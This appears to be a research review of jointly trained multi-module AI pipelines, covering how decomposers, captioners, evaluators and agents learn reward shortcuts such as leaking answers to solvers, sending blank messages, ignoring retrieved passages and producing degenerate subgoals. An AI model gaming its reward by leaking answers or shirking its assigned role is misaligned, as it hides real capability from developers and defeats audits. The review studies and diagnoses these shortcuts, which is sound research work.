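The constraint lowered accuracy by 0.067, or about 12 questions, and raised the swapped-passage score by 0.280. Without it, the reader gradually followed the passages less during training, with no sudden jump like the decomposer's.

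The swapped-passage score clearly fell from its starting value of 0.86, but the decline could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.32. Cao and colleagues write that the score fell to 0.54, but their table lists 0.589 at epoch 9. The two numbers may come from different points in training, though the researchers don't explain the difference. In their comparison of constraint strengths, the unconstrained reader scored 0.75, with an accuracy of only 0.34.

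There is less evidence about what the reader used instead of the passages. Cao and colleagues say that it fell back on memory. But a reader that ignored the passages and remembered every original answer would score 0 on the swapped test, because each swap reverses the correct answer. They put the score for a reader that ignores the passages at 0.506, about what coin tossing would give. So the reader may partly have learned to guess where it used to decline to answer, since guessing earns more reward.

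The unrelated-passage test doesn't settle this either. Cao and colleagues take the score of 0.187 as confirmation that the reader had learned to answer from memory regardless of the passage. If it did this for every question, its score should have been close to the 0.447 it got with retrieved passages. The untrained model scored 0.205 on the same kind of test. Supervised training may have taught the reader to decline to answer, and reinforcement learning may then have undone some of that.

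The constrained reader's scores also give a rough estimate of how weak the retriever was. The reader was right 87% of the time when given clear evidence, but only 38% of the time with the passages the retriever found. If it declined to answer whenever the passages didn't help, the retriever found useful ones for about 0.380/0.869 = 44% of the questions. With a retriever that weak, a reader can gain a lot by answering without evidence.

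### Captions that contain the answer

Captioners can leak answers too. In *Seeing with You*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe this as a key failure that they had to suppress in their training method, PRCO. In PRCO, a single vision-language model plays two roles. As the observer, it sees the image and question and writes a caption with the relevant details. As the solver, it answers the question using the caption and, for most of training, the image. The observer's prompt includes an instruction not to give the final answer.

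Miao and colleagues added a leakage check to the observer's reward. A separate 8-billion-parameter model reads the question and the caption and decides whether the caption gives away the answer. The solver attempts the question eight times with each caption, and the caption's reward is

(1 − L) × (correct attempts / 8),

where L is 1 if the checker finds a leak and 0 otherwise. A caption that leads to seven correct attempts therefore earns 0.875, or nothing if the checker flags it.

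They don't report how often captions leaked, with or without the check, but they do report the pipeline's accuracy without the check and the effect of other changes. The scores below are averages over eight benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42.45 |
| Full method | 49.63 |
| Without the leakage check | 48.68 |
| Solver never sees the image during training | 47.74 |
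| Solver sees the image from the start | 47.16 |

Removing the leakage check lowered the average score by 0.95 points, mostly because the score on WeMath, a set of visual maths problems, fell from 50.29 to 44.19. The average over the other seven benchmarks fell by only about 0.2 points, and two of those scores rose. Miao and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so chance could explain much of this pattern. The experiment provides little evidence that leakage lowered accuracy in general, and no evidence about how common leakage was.

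Gou and colleagues measured how common this can become by tracking the share of their captioner's outputs that contained an actual caption. The share dropped quickly during training as the captioner began to solve the problems itself. They then deducted 0.1 from the reward whenever an output led to the right answer but contained no caption. With this penalty, the share stayed above 95% for the first 150 training steps, and average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 52.2% to 53.2%.

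Such a small penalty can work partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all four outputs for a question lead to the right answer, but one contains no caption. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, and their standard deviation is about 0.043, so the output without a caption gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58. But if the other captions lead to wrong answers, the output without a caption still has the highest reward in the group. The penalty therefore works best on questions where an honest caption is good enough for the reasoner to answer correctly.

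The penalty didn't remove the behaviour completely. Gou and colleagues read 400 outputs from the captioner trained with the penalty and judged 19 to be bare solutions or otherwise invalid captions. The automatic check had missed five of these. In one example, the captioner's output was introduced as a description of the image but then calculated the circumference of a circle.

Leakage is also harder to define for captions than for sub-questions. If the question asks what time a clock shows, a good caption might say that the hands point to 3:15, which is the answer. Gou and colleagues therefore penalised missing captions instead of all captions that contained part of the solution. When they tried the stricter rule, accuracy fell to 51.1%, lower than with no penalty at all. That result may be a mistake, because the paper prints the same seven benchmark scores for two other experiments.

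### When the solver doesn't need the caption

In PRCO, the solver could also take a shortcut by ignoring the caption and working directly from the image. Miao and colleagues found that it tended to do this if it had the image from the start. They therefore used a "caption-first warm-up", withholding the image for the first 40 of 200 training steps so that the solver had to learn to use captions first.

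Without the warm-up, the observer can lose its training signal. Suppose the solver answers a question correctly in six out of eight attempts, whatever the caption contains. All four captions for that question then get a reward of 0.75, so their advantages are all zero and the observer learns nothing about which caption was best. Miao and colleagues saw signs of this when they left out the warm-up, as the differences between caption rewards shrank rapidly. Guu and colleagues' retriever lost its signal in the same way when the language model ignored the documents it retrieved.

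A solver may do better by relying on the image, since a caption leaves out details. Withholding the image throughout training lowered the average score by 1.89 points. The warm-up withheld it only at first, which gave the captions time to become useful and still let the solver use the image later.

Gou and colleagues had a similar problem when they gave the reasoner the vision model's tentative solution along with the caption during caption training. Final accuracy was 49.5%, compared with 53.2% when the reasoner received only the caption and 50.5% with no caption training. They explain that the reasoner could rely on the solution, so the correctness of its answer was a poor measure of the caption's quality.

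Training on the final answer can also leave a model weak at one part of a task even when the model isn't divided into modules. Miao and colleagues trained an ordinary vision-language model with GRPO and used GPT-5.1 to sort its mistakes on WeMath by cause. Perception errors, such as misreading a diagram, fell by only 7.6%, while reasoning errors fell much more. With PRCO, perception errors fell by 39.2% and reasoning errors by 23.8%. These figures compare whole training methods, which differ in their rewards, number of attempts and other settings, so they don't show how much the leakage check or the warm-up contributed.

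They do suggest that a separate reward for captions can improve perception. Miao and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 rate four captions for each of 200 questions. When it preferred one caption to another, the preferred caption also had the higher reward 73.5% of the time. One reason for the disagreements may be the solver. Miao and colleagues point out that a useful caption can get a low reward if the solver can't use it. A weak solver can make a good sub-question look bad in the same way.

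### Changing the strength of the reasoner

Gou and colleagues come closer than Cao and colleagues to testing how a partner module's strength affects the module being trained. They trained the same captioner with rewards from three frozen reasoners of similar size but different ability, then tested every version with the strongest of the three.

| Reasoner that supplied the reward | Final accuracy with a 7-billion-parameter captioner | Captions during training |
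|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (weakest) | 51.9% | Very long, some with incorrect solutions |
| R1-Distilled-7B | 53.2% | About 650 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B (strongest) | 51.3% | About 150 tokens |

Training with the weakest reasoner seems to have led the captioner to do some of the reasoning itself, as you would expect if a weak partner makes shortcuts more rewarding. But Gou and colleagues offer this as speculation, and they didn't count how many captions contained solutions under each reasoner. Their penalty for missing captions wouldn't have prevented such solutions, because it allows a solution next to a caption.

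The strongest reasoner caused a different problem. Gou and colleagues suggest that it could often answer correctly from a short caption, so the captioner had little reason to include more detail. A stronger reasoner may therefore give the captioner less reason to solve the problem itself, but also less reason to describe the image thoroughly. Final accuracy doesn't separate these two effects, and the differences in accuracy are only one or two percentage points.

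Gou and colleagues also used GRPO to train a reasoner, Qwen3-8B, on captions from the captioner they had already optimised. The reward fluctuated without a clear upward trend, and average accuracy went from 53.2% to 53.3%. They think the reasoner was already good at using captions and had little left to learn.

If the captions contained much of the solution, the reasoner would also have had little practice at solving problems, as in the lock-in described earlier. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because Gou and colleagues didn't train a second reasoner on ordinary captions. Most of the remaining errors could also have come from details missing from the captions, which a text-only reasoner couldn't recover with any amount of training.

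### A trained decomposer that apparently didn't leak

In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) present A²D, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a decomposer to help another model solve maths problems. They found no sign that the decomposer's sub-questions revealed the answers, which seems to contradict Cao and colleagues' result.

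The decomposer and the proxy reasoner, the model that tried out its sub-questions, both started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each decomposition, the proxy reasoner attempted the original problem several times with the sub-questions as hints. The decomposer received a reward of 1 if at least one attempt was correct and its output had the required format, and 0 otherwise.

After training, the decomposer typically wrote two sub-questions with a combined length of 50 to 60 tokens. They were often very general. For example, in one problem, a class has 50 students, of whom 28 are in a maths club, 21 are in a science club and 6 are in neither, and the task is to find how many are in both. The decomposer's first sub-question was how to "apply principles of set theory for a solution", and its second was how to set up equations.

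The evidence that the answers didn't leak is limited. Chen and colleagues searched the sub-questions for phrases such as "Answer:" and "Answer is" and found none. But a decomposer can include an answer without using such a phrase, and the search would not flag a sub-question like "What is the population of Nepal?" Still, the sub-questions in their example clearly leave all of the calculation to the reasoner.

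This decomposer might have leaked less than Cao and colleagues' for two reasons. The proxy reasoner was as capable as the decomposer, at least at the start, so there was no obvious weakness to work around. It also received the original problem, so it could succeed even if the sub-questions were useless. Cao and colleagues' solver had to work through the sub-questions one at a time, and a bad one could ruin the whole run.

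Giving a reward when at least one of several attempts succeeds also makes leaking less attractive. Suppose either model can solve a problem 30% of the time. If the proxy reasoner makes eight independent attempts, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁸ = 94%. If the decomposer writes down its own answer and the reasoner copies it every time, all eight attempts are right or wrong together, so the chance of success stays at 30%. With a single attempt, both routes succeed 30% of the time. These numbers are made up, and real attempts at the same problem tend to fail together, so the actual difference would be smaller, but the reward still favours hints that leave room for different approaches.

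Chen and colleagues also trained a version that earned its reward from a single attempt and had no format requirement. On the problem about the two clubs, it wrote out the entire solution, ending with the correct answer, 5. So a decomposer can learn to give away the answer even when its partner starts out just as capable. This is only one example, and because they changed two things at once, we can't tell whether the single attempt or the missing format rule was responsible.

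The trained decomposer's sub-questions did help. Chen and colleagues found that, averaged over four maths benchmarks, at least one of several attempts succeeded 38.2% of the time with these sub-questions and 34.2% of the time with sub-questions from the untrained decomposer.

Good hints can still leave the downstream model with too little practice. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a reasoner with the sub-questions always in its prompt. On a set of competition problems, it did better for the first 100 training steps than a reasoner that received hints only when it was struggling, but then it stopped improving and fell behind. They attribute this to overreliance on the hints.

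## Do modules take shortcuts when none of them is weak?

Modules can take shortcuts even when none of them is weak. In several experiments, every role started as the same model, yet one role stopped contributing or took over another's work. So when one module does another's job, the other isn't necessarily too weak to do it.

In the break-even model, leaking can succeed more often than honest decomposition even when neither module is weak. Suppose the decomposer and the solver are equally good and each gets a single step right with probability 0.775. With two steps and the other numbers as before, honest decomposition succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.775² = 0.54, compared with 0.57 for leaking. Leaking is slightly better because copying an answer goes wrong less often than writing good sub-questions. But because the gap is so small, leaking would take more than ten times as long to spread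 as in the first example.

### An agent that sends blank messages

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns working on a maths problem. A "meta-thinking" agent plans and checks the work, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. Both use the same weights and differ only in their prompts. ReMA trains them with a version of GRPO that gives every turn the reward for the final answer.

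After training, the reasoning agent often sent blank messages or repeated what the meta-thinking agent had written. In one problem, the agents had to count the ways to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The meta-thinking agent did the whole calculation itself, overlooked the second E and got 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoning agent sent a blank message, then gave 2,520 as the final answer.

Zhang and colleagues call this a lazy agent, a term from earlier research on cooperative multi-agent learning, such as Sunehag and colleagues' 2017 work. Zhang's team estimated each agent's influence by blocking attention to one of its messages and measuring how much the prediction of the next message changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero.

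| Version of the 7-billion-parameter system | Score on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0 |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4 |
| Trained with ReMA, with a prompt against trivial replies | 75.6 |
| Trained with Zhang and colleagues' method | 78.4 |

The drop on MATH500 after ReMA training is three of the 500 problems, which could easily be chance. Across seven benchmarks, ReMA training raised the average from 50.2 to 52.0. But a single model trained with ordinary GRPO averaged 55.1, so using a second agent had no overall benefit on these benchmarks.

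The prompt in the third row included instructions for the meta-thinking agent not to give blank replies and not to focus on calculating the final answer. The second instruction wasn't in the original prompt, so some of the apparent shortcuts in ReMA may come from loosely defined roles.

### Does the training formula favour short exchanges?

Zhang and colleagues mainly blame a detail of the training formula. ReMA divides each exchange's contribution to the update by its number of turns, so that long exchanges don't dominate. Let Z be the update that one turn would contribute without this division, and T the number of turns in the exchange. The turn's actual contribution is then

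g = Z / T.

Their theorem compares a short and a long exchange that begin in the same way and earn the same reward. If κ is the size of Z in the long exchange divided by its size in the short one, then

size of g (short) / size of g (long) = (T_long / T_short) / κ.

The short exchange has the larger effect whenever κ is less than T_long / T_short. For example, suppose one exchange takes two turns, the other takes four, and Z is the same size in both. The short exchange contributes Z/2 and the long one Z/4, so a correct answer reinforces the choices in the short exchange twice as strongly as those in the long one.

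In the first 20 training steps, lazy exchanges, meaning those with blank or copied messages, had fewer turns on average than the others. Dividing by the number of turns therefore tends to reinforce lazy exchanges more when both kinds lead to the right answer.

But the division also makes the penalty larger when a short exchange fails. Zhang and colleagues write that the shorter of two failed exchanges is penalised less, which contradicts their own inequality. Consider four runs on one question:

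| Exchange | Answer | Advantage | Advantage divided by turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two turns | Right | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Two turns | Wrong | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Four turns | Right | +0.5 | +0.125 |
| Four turns | Wrong | −0.5 | −0.125 |

The two-turn runs cancel out, and so do the four-turn runs. If every exchange is either short or long and both kinds succeed equally often, the division favours neither on average.

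It can favour short exchanges if some other kind of run does worse than both. Suppose the two wrong answers came from six-turn exchanges instead. The two-turn run would then get +0.25 and the four-turn run +0.125, with no wrong answers in either style to cancel these gains, so the short style would become more common relative to the four-turn one. This may happen often early in training, when many runs fail for unrelated reasons. If both styles did worse than average, though, the short one would decline faster.

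The experiments don't settle how much the division matters. When Zhang and colleagues put it back into their own method, accuracy fell on all four benchmarks they tested, by 1.6 to 7.5 points. They didn't report how often the agents sent blanks in that version, and they say removing the division only partly solves the problem.

Another, simpler explanation resembles the lock-in described earlier. Once the meta-thinking agent solves problems by itself, blank replies along the way don't lower the reward.

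The full method also gives a bonus to messages that influence the next one, and it lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, which the model first learned from examples made with GPT-4o. The score of 78.4 therefore reflects several changes at once. As printed, the influence formula has the wrong sign and would reward messages with less influence, so anyone reproducing the method should check it.

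### Roles with short outputs can dominate training

Zeng and colleagues found another way that training can hold back a capable module. In each of their 36 trained workflows, every role started from the same Qwen3 model, which had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. They tested the voting workflow described earlier and two other designs. In one, an evaluator can send a generator's answer back for revision. In the other, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers attempt the problem and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

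When all roles share one set of trainable weights, their updates compete. The training code averages the loss over the tokens of each output, so long and short outputs count equally. But each token's gradient points in a slightly different direction, and the gradients partly cancel when averaged. The average gradient from an output of thousands of tokens therefore tends to be smaller than that from an output of a hundred.

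In one voting run on maths problems, the aggregator wrote 163 tokens on average and each voter wrote 2,241. If each token's push were equally strong and in an unrelated direction, the average push over an output would shrink with the square root of its length. One aggregator output would then have √(2241/163) = 3.7 times the effect of one voter output. The three voters together would have √3 times the effect of one, so the aggregator would account for 3.7/(3.7 + √3) = 68% of the total.

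Zeng and colleagues found that the actual imbalance was even larger. The aggregator's share was 76% to 90%, although it makes only one of the four calls in each run. On coding problems, where the aggregator and the voters wrote outputs of similar length, its share was 15% to 33%.

The voters in the maths run learned slowly as a result. After 300 steps, they answered 38% of problems correctly, compared with 50% for the same model trained alone. Someone who looked only at the finished workflow might conclude that the voters needed a bigger model.

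To test this explanation, Zeng and colleagues gave more weight to roles with longer outputs. The workflow then reached 90% of its expected gain after 136 steps instead of 281. Early in training, the reweighting closed 56% of the gap between these voters and voters with their own adapter. So the imbalance explains a good part, but not all, of the slow learning.

It also can't explain why solving roles (voters, workers and generators) with their own adapters ended below the model trained alone. They were 9 to 12 points behind, averaged over the maths checkpoints. The shared reward seems partly responsible, since about a quarter of the voter outputs it rewarded were wrong. But voters still fell behind when Zeng and colleagues scored each one on its own answer, and a generator trained by itself with the same number of samples and updates fell behind too.

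That suggests the updates caused the decline. Three voters share an adapter, so it was updated three times in every training step, while the aggregator's adapter was updated once. Merging the three updates into one delayed the decline, and the workflow eventually became more accurate than the single model. Zeng and colleagues ran each of these experiments only once, so the exact numbers could change with another seed.

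### When one role covers for another

This kind of decline can look just like a capability mismatch. In the 4-billion-parameter workflow with workers and a synthesizer, each type of role had its own adapter. Between steps 100 and 180, the workers' accuracy on maths fell from 56% to 34%, and the share of their outputs that hit the length limit rose from 20% to 62%. The whole workflow's accuracy fell only from 68% to 61%.

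By step 180, at least one worker had the right answer on only 47% of problems. The synthesizer correctly answered another 16%, where every worker had been wrong. The workers had started as the same model as the synthesizer and had been much better 80 steps earlier, but a developer looking only at step 180 would see weak workers and a synthesizer solving problems for them.

In the workflow with an evaluator, answers leak between equally strong modules. The evaluator is supposed to return a verdict and a critique, but it sometimes stated the correct answer before the generator had found it. The table covers maths problems that the generator first got wrong and the workflow later got right. Each role had its own adapter.

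| Model size | Problems corrected | Evaluator stated the answer first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 408 | 344 (84%) |
| 1.7 billion | 293 | 88 (30%) |
| 4 billion | 503 | 34 (7%) |

For the smallest model, the share rose from 25% at step 100 to 84% by step 230. The answers seem to have helped, since accuracy fell from 39.5% to 34.3% when Zeng and colleagues replaced this evaluator with a simple rule that told the generator to continue whenever its answer was cut off. The same replacement made no clear difference for the two larger models.

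One plausible reason is the length limit. The smallest generator hit it on 90% of its first attempts, and the evaluator then had a fresh allowance of tokens to finish the calculation. Size also matters, since the larger models leaked much less. But the evaluator was no stronger than the generator, so a developer can't rule out leakage just by using the same model for every role.

### Modules that fail to learn together

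Glasmachers (2017) showed in *Limits of End-to-End Learning* that joint training can fail even when every module can do its job. He built a small neural network that plans five moves for a robot on a grid. A world model predicts where each move leads and what reward it earns, and an action selector uses those predictions to choose moves. Both modules could represent the perfect solution exactly.

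Joint training succeeded in only 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot learned to turn on the spot, which earned no reward but avoided penalties. The action selector needed a good world model to find the goal, and the world model needed the action selector to explore enough of the grid. When Glasmachers trained the world model first, on random moves, and then the action selector, both learned reliably.

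In a second experiment, he stacked identical modules that each had to pass on which of ten inputs was active. A single module learned this easily, but each extra module increased the training time roughly tenfold. With five modules, eight of ten runs hadn't succeeded after a billion gradient computations.

These networks are tiny, and the world model learned from its observations rather than the final reward, so the success rates don't carry over to language models. The failure also differs from a shortcut that improves performance, because the whole system performs badly. Still, a developer who inspected the robot's poor world model might replace it with a larger one when it only needed better training data.

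### The same behaviour without training

Models may also ignore a division of labour before any reward has changed their weights. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) tested teams in which the same model played a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer. They then replaced the three role prompts with one generic prompt and kept the order of turns and the number of calls the same.

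Without the role instructions, the agents mostly stopped dividing the work and behaved more like three solvers working one after another. This isn't surprising, because the generic prompt also asked every agent for its current best answer. The team's first submitted answer was no less accurate, which is more informative because it suggests the models could handle these problems without dividing the work.

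A trained planner that gives away answers may have done so from the start, as Cao and colleagues' decomposer sometimes did. Only an increase during training can be a result of the reward.

Yang and colleagues also found that roles can make a capable team look weak. An evaluator that knew the correct answer gave the team a hint if its solution was wrong, but only after the Reviewer approved it. The Reviewer often withheld approval, so the team received less feedback and corrected fewer of its mistakes.

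A follow-up test on 400 maths problems with the model gemma-4 kept the role prompts but submitted an answer in every round. The share of wrong first answers that the team later corrected rose from 19.8% to 61.3%. This shows that the approval rule, not the model's ability, was holding the team back. The agents may not have become better at using each piece of feedback, since more submissions also gave them more chances to get the answer right.

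### Shortcuts around a tool that works well

Some shortcuts may depend on a module being good at something. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that could call a web search or run Python code. Its training questions were half factual and half mathematical. In some runs, they added an irrelevant tag, such as one resembling a web-index reference, to every factual question.

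The model learned to associate the tag with searching. When the tag appeared on simple maths problems, the rate of search calls rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so the problem would have been hard to detect from the final score.

Tags that suggested programming had no comparable effect when Yang and colleagues added them to the maths questions instead. They attribute this to how well the model could use each tool. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths barely changed. It had learned to use search well but made little progress with Python, so it had no successful habit for the tag to trigger.

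But competence alone wasn't enough; the tag also had to suggest the right tool. Programming tags on the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points. With only two tools, one model and one run per setting, the experiment can't show that shortcuts grow steadily as a model gets better at using a tool.

This is shortcut learning in Geirhos and colleagues' sense, because the model responds to a spurious cue. The extra searches don't raise the reward the way a leaked answer does. But a developer could easily misread them as a sign that the model can't do the maths by itself.

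### Telling the causes apart

Several of these causes can occur at once, and any of them can occur alongside a capability mismatch, so finding one doesn't prove that every module is strong enough.

| Cause | What the developer sees | Check that separates it from a capability mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Capability mismatch, for comparison | A strong module does a weak module's work | Retrain with a stronger version of the weak module. The shortcut should shrink. |
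| Division by the number of turns | Blank or copied messages and shorter exchanges | Retrain without the division and count the blanks. |
| Unequal shares of a shared update | A role with long outputs learns slowly | Measure each role's share of the update, then reweight the roles or give each its own adapter. |
| Too many updates to one role | A role gets worse after a good start, and a later role covers for it | Test the role by itself at an earlier checkpoint. |
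| Modules that depend on each other to learn | The reward stays low and a module seems useless | Train that module separately, with suitable data or a partner that already works. |
| Habits from before training | Several modules answer the whole question | Run the same test on the untrained pipeline. |
| A rule that blocks feedback | The team rarely corrects its mistakes | Submit an answer in every round without changing the models. |
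| A spurious cue | A module calls a tool it doesn't need | Ask the same question with and without the cue. |

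## When is changed behaviour useful adaptation rather than a shortcut?

A module that works with a weak partner should adapt to it. Suppose a small solver can look up a date in a passage but can't compare two events. A good decomposer would stop asking "Which opened first, the Eiffel Tower or the Brooklyn Bridge?" and ask for each date, then ask which number is smaller. The designer may not have planned those sub-questions, but the solver still finds the answer, so departing from the plan is not a fault in itself.

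### A decomposer that learns what its partner can solve

The best evidence that such adaptation can help comes from program synthesis. In *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which a system sees a few example inputs and outputs and has to find a program that turns each input into its output. In one task, the list [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] should become [14, 4]. The reference program subtracts 2 from every number, keeps the positive results and doubles them.

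The decomposer predicts the list that the next step should produce, called a subgoal. Here the first subgoal is [7, −1, 2, −2, −1]. A second model, the synthesizer, takes the available lists and the subgoal and writes one line of code meant to produce the subgoal from those lists. The system runs that line, adds the result to the available lists and moves on to the next step.

Earlier systems trained the decomposer only to imitate subgoals from reference programs. This rewards subgoals that are close to the reference, whether or not the synthesizer can reach them. For example, [7, 0, 2, 3, −1] matches the correct subgoal in three of five places, so the penalty is small. But no single operation can produce it, because the two 1s in the input would have to become different numbers.

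Zenkner's team kept the imitation signal and added feedback from the synthesizer, which they had already trained and frozen. The decomposer samples a subgoal, and its reward depends on how probable the synthesizer then finds the reference code for that step:

R(subgoal) = log p(reference code | current lists, subgoal).

The advantage is this reward minus the reward for the decomposer's most likely subgoal. A subgoal can therefore have a positive advantage without resembling the reference subgoal, as long as it makes the right code easier for this synthesizer to find.

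The table compares the two ways of training on Deepcoder, a set of list-processing tasks. The numbers are averages over five seeds.

| | Imitation only | Imitation plus feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoals that match the reference | 79.2% | 31.7% |
| Steps where the synthesizer writes the reference code | 73.0% | 87.2% |
| Tasks solved | 66.5% | 73.6% |
| Tasks solved, with longer programs than in training | 33.3% | 40.7% |

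The adapted decomposer matched the reference far less often, yet the pipeline solved more tasks. The same happened on a second set of list tasks, Lambdabeam. The Lambdabeam version also solved 42.3% of 129 tasks that other researchers wrote to study how people learn rules, compared with 33.0% for imitation alone. On string tasks where the order of the steps is fixed, the adapted and imitation-only versions both solved 94.1%. The gain therefore seems to come from choosing among possible decompositions.

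The adapted pipeline's subgoals sometimes worked better for this synthesizer than the reference subgoals. Out of 2,000 tasks in each set, the adapted pipeline solved about 63 on Deepcoder and 110 on Lambdabeam that the synthesizer failed to solve even when given every reference subgoal. In one case, it found a four-step program where the reference program took five. But the reference subgoals were much better overall, and with them the synthesizer solved 94.7% of the ordinary Deepcoder tasks.

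Three differences limit how far this experiment can be compared with Cao and colleagues'. The reward covers one step at a time and uses the reference code, so it isn't end-to-end, and only the decomposer learns from it. The two modules are also small networks of the same size, so the synthesizer has blind spots but isn't a weak model paired with a stronger one.

### Is it still decomposing?

The results could also reflect a shortcut. During its own training, the synthesizer learned to predict the next line of code from the task's final output, without a subgoal. A decomposer could therefore earn a good reward by passing on the final output unchanged and leaving the planning to the synthesizer.

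Two published numbers fit this explanation. In the test with longer programs, each reference program has five steps, and only the last subgoal is the final output. A decomposer that always passed on the final output would therefore match the reference on 20% of steps. The adapted decomposer matched it on 21.5% of steps in Deepcoder and 21.4% in Lambdabeam.

This may be a coincidence, and in at least one published example the decomposer did produce a genuine intermediate list. Zenkner and colleagues don't report how often it copied the final output. They could test whether the decomposer's predictions help by removing it and giving the synthesizer the final output at every step. If that solved as many tasks, the decomposer's adaptation would mostly consist of no longer hindering the synthesizer.

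The synthesizer's unusual training may also explain part of the gain. On ordinary Deepcoder tasks, the adapted pipeline wasn't significantly better than an older pipeline whose synthesizer had learned from reference subgoals and whose decomposer was trained only by imitation. It was better on longer Deepcoder tasks and on Lambdabeam.

### When feedback from the partner is the only signal

Zenkner and colleagues also trained the decomposer without the imitation signal. During training, the share of its subgoals that matched the reference fell to between 2% and 9%, compared with 75% to 80% with both signals. They don't explain why the share with both signals was so much higher in training than in the test, where it was 31.7%.

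The reward still rose without imitation. By the end, the synthesizer wrote the reference code at 58% to 60% of Deepcoder training steps, compared with 70% to 73% with both signals. However, the pipeline solved fewer than 20% of new tasks. This test used a single seed, but the drop is large.

Zenkner and colleagues conclude that the decomposer had found degenerate subgoals that happened to work with the synthesizer on the training tasks. These subgoals are a little like the private codes in selective rationalization, except that the synthesizer was frozen, so the decomposer had to find inputs that the synthesizer already responded to. The rising reward looked like adaptation in both versions, and they could be distinguished only by testing on new tasks.

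### Why keep the roles if accuracy rises?

Cao and colleagues argue that designers divide a task for reasons that the final score doesn't measure. Their most concrete case is a change in the documents. A reader that answers from memory is accurate only while its memory matches them. The test with swapped passages simulates such a change, and the constraint raised the reader's score on it by 0.280.

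How much this matters depends on how many answers change. On unchanged questions, the constrained reader was 0.067 less accurate. If a share u of the answers changed and the retriever always found the new passage, the constraint would pay for itself when

0.280 × u > 0.067 × (1 − u),

which means when u is above 19%. With a retriever that finds a useful passage only 44% of the time, as estimated earlier, the threshold rises to about 35%. Few document collections change that much at once. But this calculation treats a refusal as being as bad as a wrong answer. In medicine or law, a reader that declines to answer may be much less harmful than one that gives last year's rule with confidence, and then the constraint pays off with far fewer changes.

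Cost is another reason. Cheap parallel solvers save no money if the decomposer writes the answers itself, because the developer then pays for the large model to solve the problem and for the small one to copy the result.

Cao and colleagues' pipeline is a weak example of this saving, though. Its decomposer reads the supporting passages before writing anything, so the expensive model has already read them. The steps in MuSiQue questions also form chains, so few can run in parallel.

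Leaked answers also make auditing harder. Someone checking the Mount Everest question would see the sub-question "What is the population of Nepal?" and a correct answer to it, but no record of how the pipeline identified the country. If the decomposer picked the wrong country, every step in the record could still look fine.

Finally, a developer may want to replace a module. Cao and colleagues suggest that a shortcut may not transfer to a new downstream module, but they didn't test this. If the shortcut is to leak the answer to the solver, it seems more likely that it would transfer, since almost any solver can copy an answer. But a better solver would no longer improve the pipeline, because the answer is already in its input.

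### Why the division may be obsolete

If the strong module can do the whole task, the designer's plan may be out of date. A leaking decomposer is then evidence that the developer should remove the solver. Some of the earlier results suggest this, such as Zeng and colleagues' finding that models with a solving role often performed worse than the same model trained alone.

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, studied whether dividing work helps coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs over many steps. Either a single agent built a whole program from a specification, or a main agent did so and could delegate parts to up to 20 subagents. The score is the share of hidden tests the finished program passed. The table covers 16 hard tasks and three successive OpenAI models.

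| Model | Single agent's score | Mean gain from subagents | Median gain | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 points | +4.9 points | 275% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 points | +6.7 points | 291% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 points | +3.1 points | 176% |

Lyu and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to better checking. The older model, working alone, tended to stop as soon as its own narrow tests passed. Adding a one-sentence instruction to probe a working copy of the target program first raised its mean score by 6.7 points and its cost by 50%. The newest model worked longer before stopping, and the same instruction didn't help it.

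The trend is less solid than the mean gains suggest. On the ten of these tasks that also belonged to a random sample, the median gain rose with each new model, from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4 points. But two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, and each comparison rests on only one to three runs. The study does consistently show that delegation is expensive. On randomly chosen tasks, a single agent matched or beat the team when both spent the same amount.

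In one of the setups, which resembles a strong module with weak partners, GPT-5.6 Sol delegated to a much cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The team averaged 74.0% on 30 random tasks, compared with 76.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol alone, a difference within the noise. Delegating cost slightly more, at $6.08 a task instead of $5.69. The agents weren't trained to work together, so training might have improved the result.

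Dividing the work helped in some very long runs. In building a program that displays differences between files, the team beat a single agent at equal cost with both models tested, possibly because the team wrote modular code while the single agent put nearly everything in one file. On a compiler, the team finished behind the single agent. A division of work that is obsolete for one task may therefore still be worthwhile for another.

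### When the division of labour is itself learned

Training can also change how a team divides its work, in which case there may be no fixed plan to depart from. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to act as a small organisation. One copy, the "CEO", hires up to eight specialists and describes their roles. They all use the same weights and receive one shared reward for what the organisation achieves before a time limit.

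Early in training, 71% of the opening plans for software projects split the program into components and gave each to a different agent. By the end, 36% did. Plans in which one agent wrote the main code and others tested or reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%. Meanwhile, average accuracy on 16 benchmarks that weren't used for training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. This average includes runs with a single agent.

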